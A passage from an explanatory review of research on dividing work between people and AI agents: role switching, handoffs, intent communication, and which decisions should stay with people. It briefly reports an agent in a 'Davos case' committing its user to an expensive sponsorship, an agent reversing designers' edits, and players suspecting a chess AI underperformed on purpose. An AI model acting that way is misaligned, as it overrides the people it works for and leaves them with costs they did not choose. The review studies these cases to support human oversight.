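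Players switched roles on 405 of 1,167 moves. Some became the hand when they had too many options, so that Maia would narrow them down. Others became the brain to stop Maia from losing a valuable piece. One player found being the brain harder because it meant thinking about what Maia would do with the piece as well as choosing it. Two players came to suspect that Maia sometimes played badly on purpose, and both became more defensive. A mistaken belief about a partner's intentions can therefore affect how people divide the work.

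The pair played worse right after a switch, losing the equivalent of 0.79 pawns on average versus 0.60 when the player kept the same role. But players may have switched because they were already struggling. The positions weren't measurably more critical before a switch, though a position can be confusing without being critical. Every player was free to switch, so the experiment can't show how they would have done with fixed roles.

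Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, studied professional designers who shared a canvas with an agent. Their first agent couldn't distinguish a designer's edits from its own. It sometimes misinterpreted or reversed the designer's edits, and designers who experienced this avoided stepping in again. A second agent, Cleo, tracked who had changed what and revised its plan when the designer's edits required it.

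Twelve designers made 255 requests to the agent Cleo. During about a third of these, they worked on the canvas at the same time as Cleo. They might finish a part that Cleo hadn't reached, or change one element to show what they wanted. When they didn't know how well Cleo could do a task, they tended to watch first. The two studies used different designers and tasks, so better tracking may not be the only reason the second group was more willing to step in.

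### The case for roles that shift with the task

Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that people and AI systems should adapt their roles to use each other's strengths. In a slightly simplified form, they say that two partners complement each other at a given step if

$$r(h, a) > \max\{r(h, \varnothing),\ r(\varnothing, a)\}$$

Here $r$ is the value of the result given what has happened so far, $h$ is the person's contribution, $a$ is the AI's contribution, and $\varnothing$ means no contribution. In other words, the pair has to do better than either partner would alone.

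Suppose a report contains 20 wrong figures. A person would find 12 of them alone, an agent would find 18, and together they would find 19. They complement each other, but the person adds only one correction. If they would find only 18 together, the person would add nothing and could do something more useful. The person might then add much more than the agent at the next step, such as writing the conclusion. If the roles are fixed at the start, they can suit both steps only if someone predicts this difference.

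Chen and colleagues also want designers to judge the collaboration over the whole task. A fluent draft may please the user now but encourage them to rely too much on the assistant later. Their argument draws on research into human teams and a workshop with 70 participants, and they haven't tested it.

Evidence from human pairs only partly supports changing roles, since some of the weaker pairs in the cooking game changed roles as much as the best ones. *HAS-Bench* (2026) found that giving users more say in coding and research tasks improved results on average, though by different amounts in each. But in the setting where users had the most say, they supplied prepared information at a fixed point, so the improvement may have come from the information itself.

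### Who may start a change?

If only the person can change the roles, they always know who should do what, but they have to notice when the agent needs help. In *Human Tool* (2026), the agent can ask for help itself, calling on the person much as it would call on a piece of software. Claude Code already pauses for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

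The difficulty is choosing when to change roles. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent. Some rarely stepped in, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and others made short corrections and handed control back. The researchers trained models to predict when a person would take over, and built an agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8 per cent higher on average than earlier users had rated the original agent.

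The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two agents, and the predictions of when people would take over were not very accurate. The best model was right about 85 per cent of the time, but people took over at only about one step in seven in the test data, so a rule that never predicted a takeover was at least as accurate. The model did identify some takeovers, though. People may have liked the new agent partly because it asked less often.

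A reasonable rule would let either partner propose a change in roles. The agent should give up control whenever the person asks, but take on more only if the person agrees, at the time or in advance. This is close to what Klein and colleagues call directability, though they derived that idea largely from human teamwork.

### How does the other partner know?

A person can change the division of work without announcing it. If a designer edits a heading, the edit could be an example for the agent to copy, separate work for the agent to leave alone, or a sign that the designer is taking over. The agent could infer the designer's intent from the edit, as in inverse planning, or ask when a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

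The person also needs to know what the agent is doing. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an agent's current state, its reasons and its next actions. An agent revising a report might show that it is editing section 3 because the figures changed, and that it will update the summary next. The current state may be enough for a familiar task, but the person probably needs all three for an unfamiliar one.

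People don't necessarily work out why a robot divided the work as it did. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), only 31 per cent of participants could identify the reason when they had no say in the division.

### When the work lasts for days

Partners who work together over several days can have access to the same documents without agreeing on which ones still apply. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which people build a shared understanding and act on it, but their understanding then diverges and they have to rebuild it.

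They saw this in their own team, which kept its goals, specifications and meeting transcripts where AI agents could read them. The agents read the goals first, but these often stayed the same while the team's thinking changed. The newer thinking might be in one of the 186 meeting transcripts, or in an agent conversation that nobody had added to the shared record.

In the same research, a scientific team had an agent ask its members structured questions before starting an analysis. Three people gave three different answers to one question, which revealed a disagreement they could settle before the agent acted. Handovers were harder because the code and analyses people passed on often didn't explain the choices behind them.

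Lindley and colleagues recommend recording the reasons for important decisions and checking that a goal is still current before a handover or an action that would be hard to undo. Checking before every action would take too much time. Their advice comes from three small case studies and research on human teams, and they haven't yet tested it.

### Which decisions should stay with people?

An agent's skill is a good reason to let it do more of the work, but not to let it choose what the work should achieve. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, AI agents had to decide whether catching more cases mattered more than keeping to a budget. A more skilled agent could estimate the costs and benefits better, but the choice would still depend on how much the hospital and its patients value each.

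A very good agent might predict what the person would choose, and that may be enough for small decisions, which the person can delegate. But people often discover what they want during the work. Son's designers noticed new preferences while watching the agent, and some of Guo's participants did not realise they cared about details such as the brand of toothpaste until the agent was about to get them wrong. An agent that settles such questions early may prevent people from finding out that they disagree with its choices.

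A separate reason is that people should be able to change decisions they have to answer for. In the Davos case, the agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship, and its user faced the bill.

The main objection is that people may have this authority in name only. If they approve whatever an agent proposes, they take the blame without having much control. One solution may be to ask them about fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 per cent of plans. Most of the individual actions were probably harmless, so the difference doesn't prove that people consider plans more carefully.

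In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes that the AI present competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. People would set how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts on an explanation, so they would keep control over how much risk to take even if the AI did most of the analysis.

### Revising a report with an agent

Suppose Leila has three days to revise a report on whether a city should close a bus route. Under a fixed division, she lists the changes, an AI assistant makes them, and she checks the result. Under a changing division, either can take over part of the work, so the assistant might lead the checking of figures while Leila rewrites the conclusion. The table shows how each arrangement could fail.

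| What happens | Fixed division | Changing division |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger figures contain an error | The agent leaves it alone because it wasn't on Leila's list | The agent looks for errors but misses this one, and Leila has stopped checking |
| Leila rewrites a paragraph herself | The agent replaces it with the version she asked for earlier | The agent treats it as a model and rewrites other paragraphs to match |
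| On the second day, a meeting decides to recommend fewer buses instead of closure | The agent follows the old instructions until Leila updates them | The agent spreads the old recommendation through the sections it leads |
| An edit weakens the recommendation | Leila misses it among 200 other edits | Leila has left the wording to the agent and doesn't see it |

Leila and the agent would probably work best by exchanging drafting and checking as needed, while Leila kept every decision about what to recommend. The agent would list edits that affect the recommendation separately from spelling corrections, and confirm the goal with her before rewriting the summary. This could still fail if the agent didn't recognise which edits mattered, for example by treating a change from "should" to "could" as a matter of style.

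### Which recommendations have researchers tested?

Studies of people working with AI support two of these recommendations. Son's studies suggest that an agent should keep track of the person's edits, and Guo's suggest that it should ask for help when the person is likely to step in. Neither Son nor Guo ran a randomized comparison of the new agent with the old one. The experimental evidence is stronger for giving one partner both responsibility for a result and the authority to change it, because appointing a safety lead helped in the sepsis task. But those teams consisted only of AI agents.

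The argument for leaving decisions about values to people doesn't depend on experiments, because it concerns who should decide, not who would decide best. Experiments can still test whether people notice when an agent has made such a decision for them.

The advice to change roles as the task changes rests mostly on analogy with human teams, since none of these studies compared fixed and changing roles on the same task. The idea that the partner with better information should lead also rests mostly on that analogy, and it fits Curioni's results with people tracing shapes. Fletcher's study of children and the cross-training experiment with a robot suggest that a person might supervise an agent better after doing some of its work, but neither tested this with an AI assistant.
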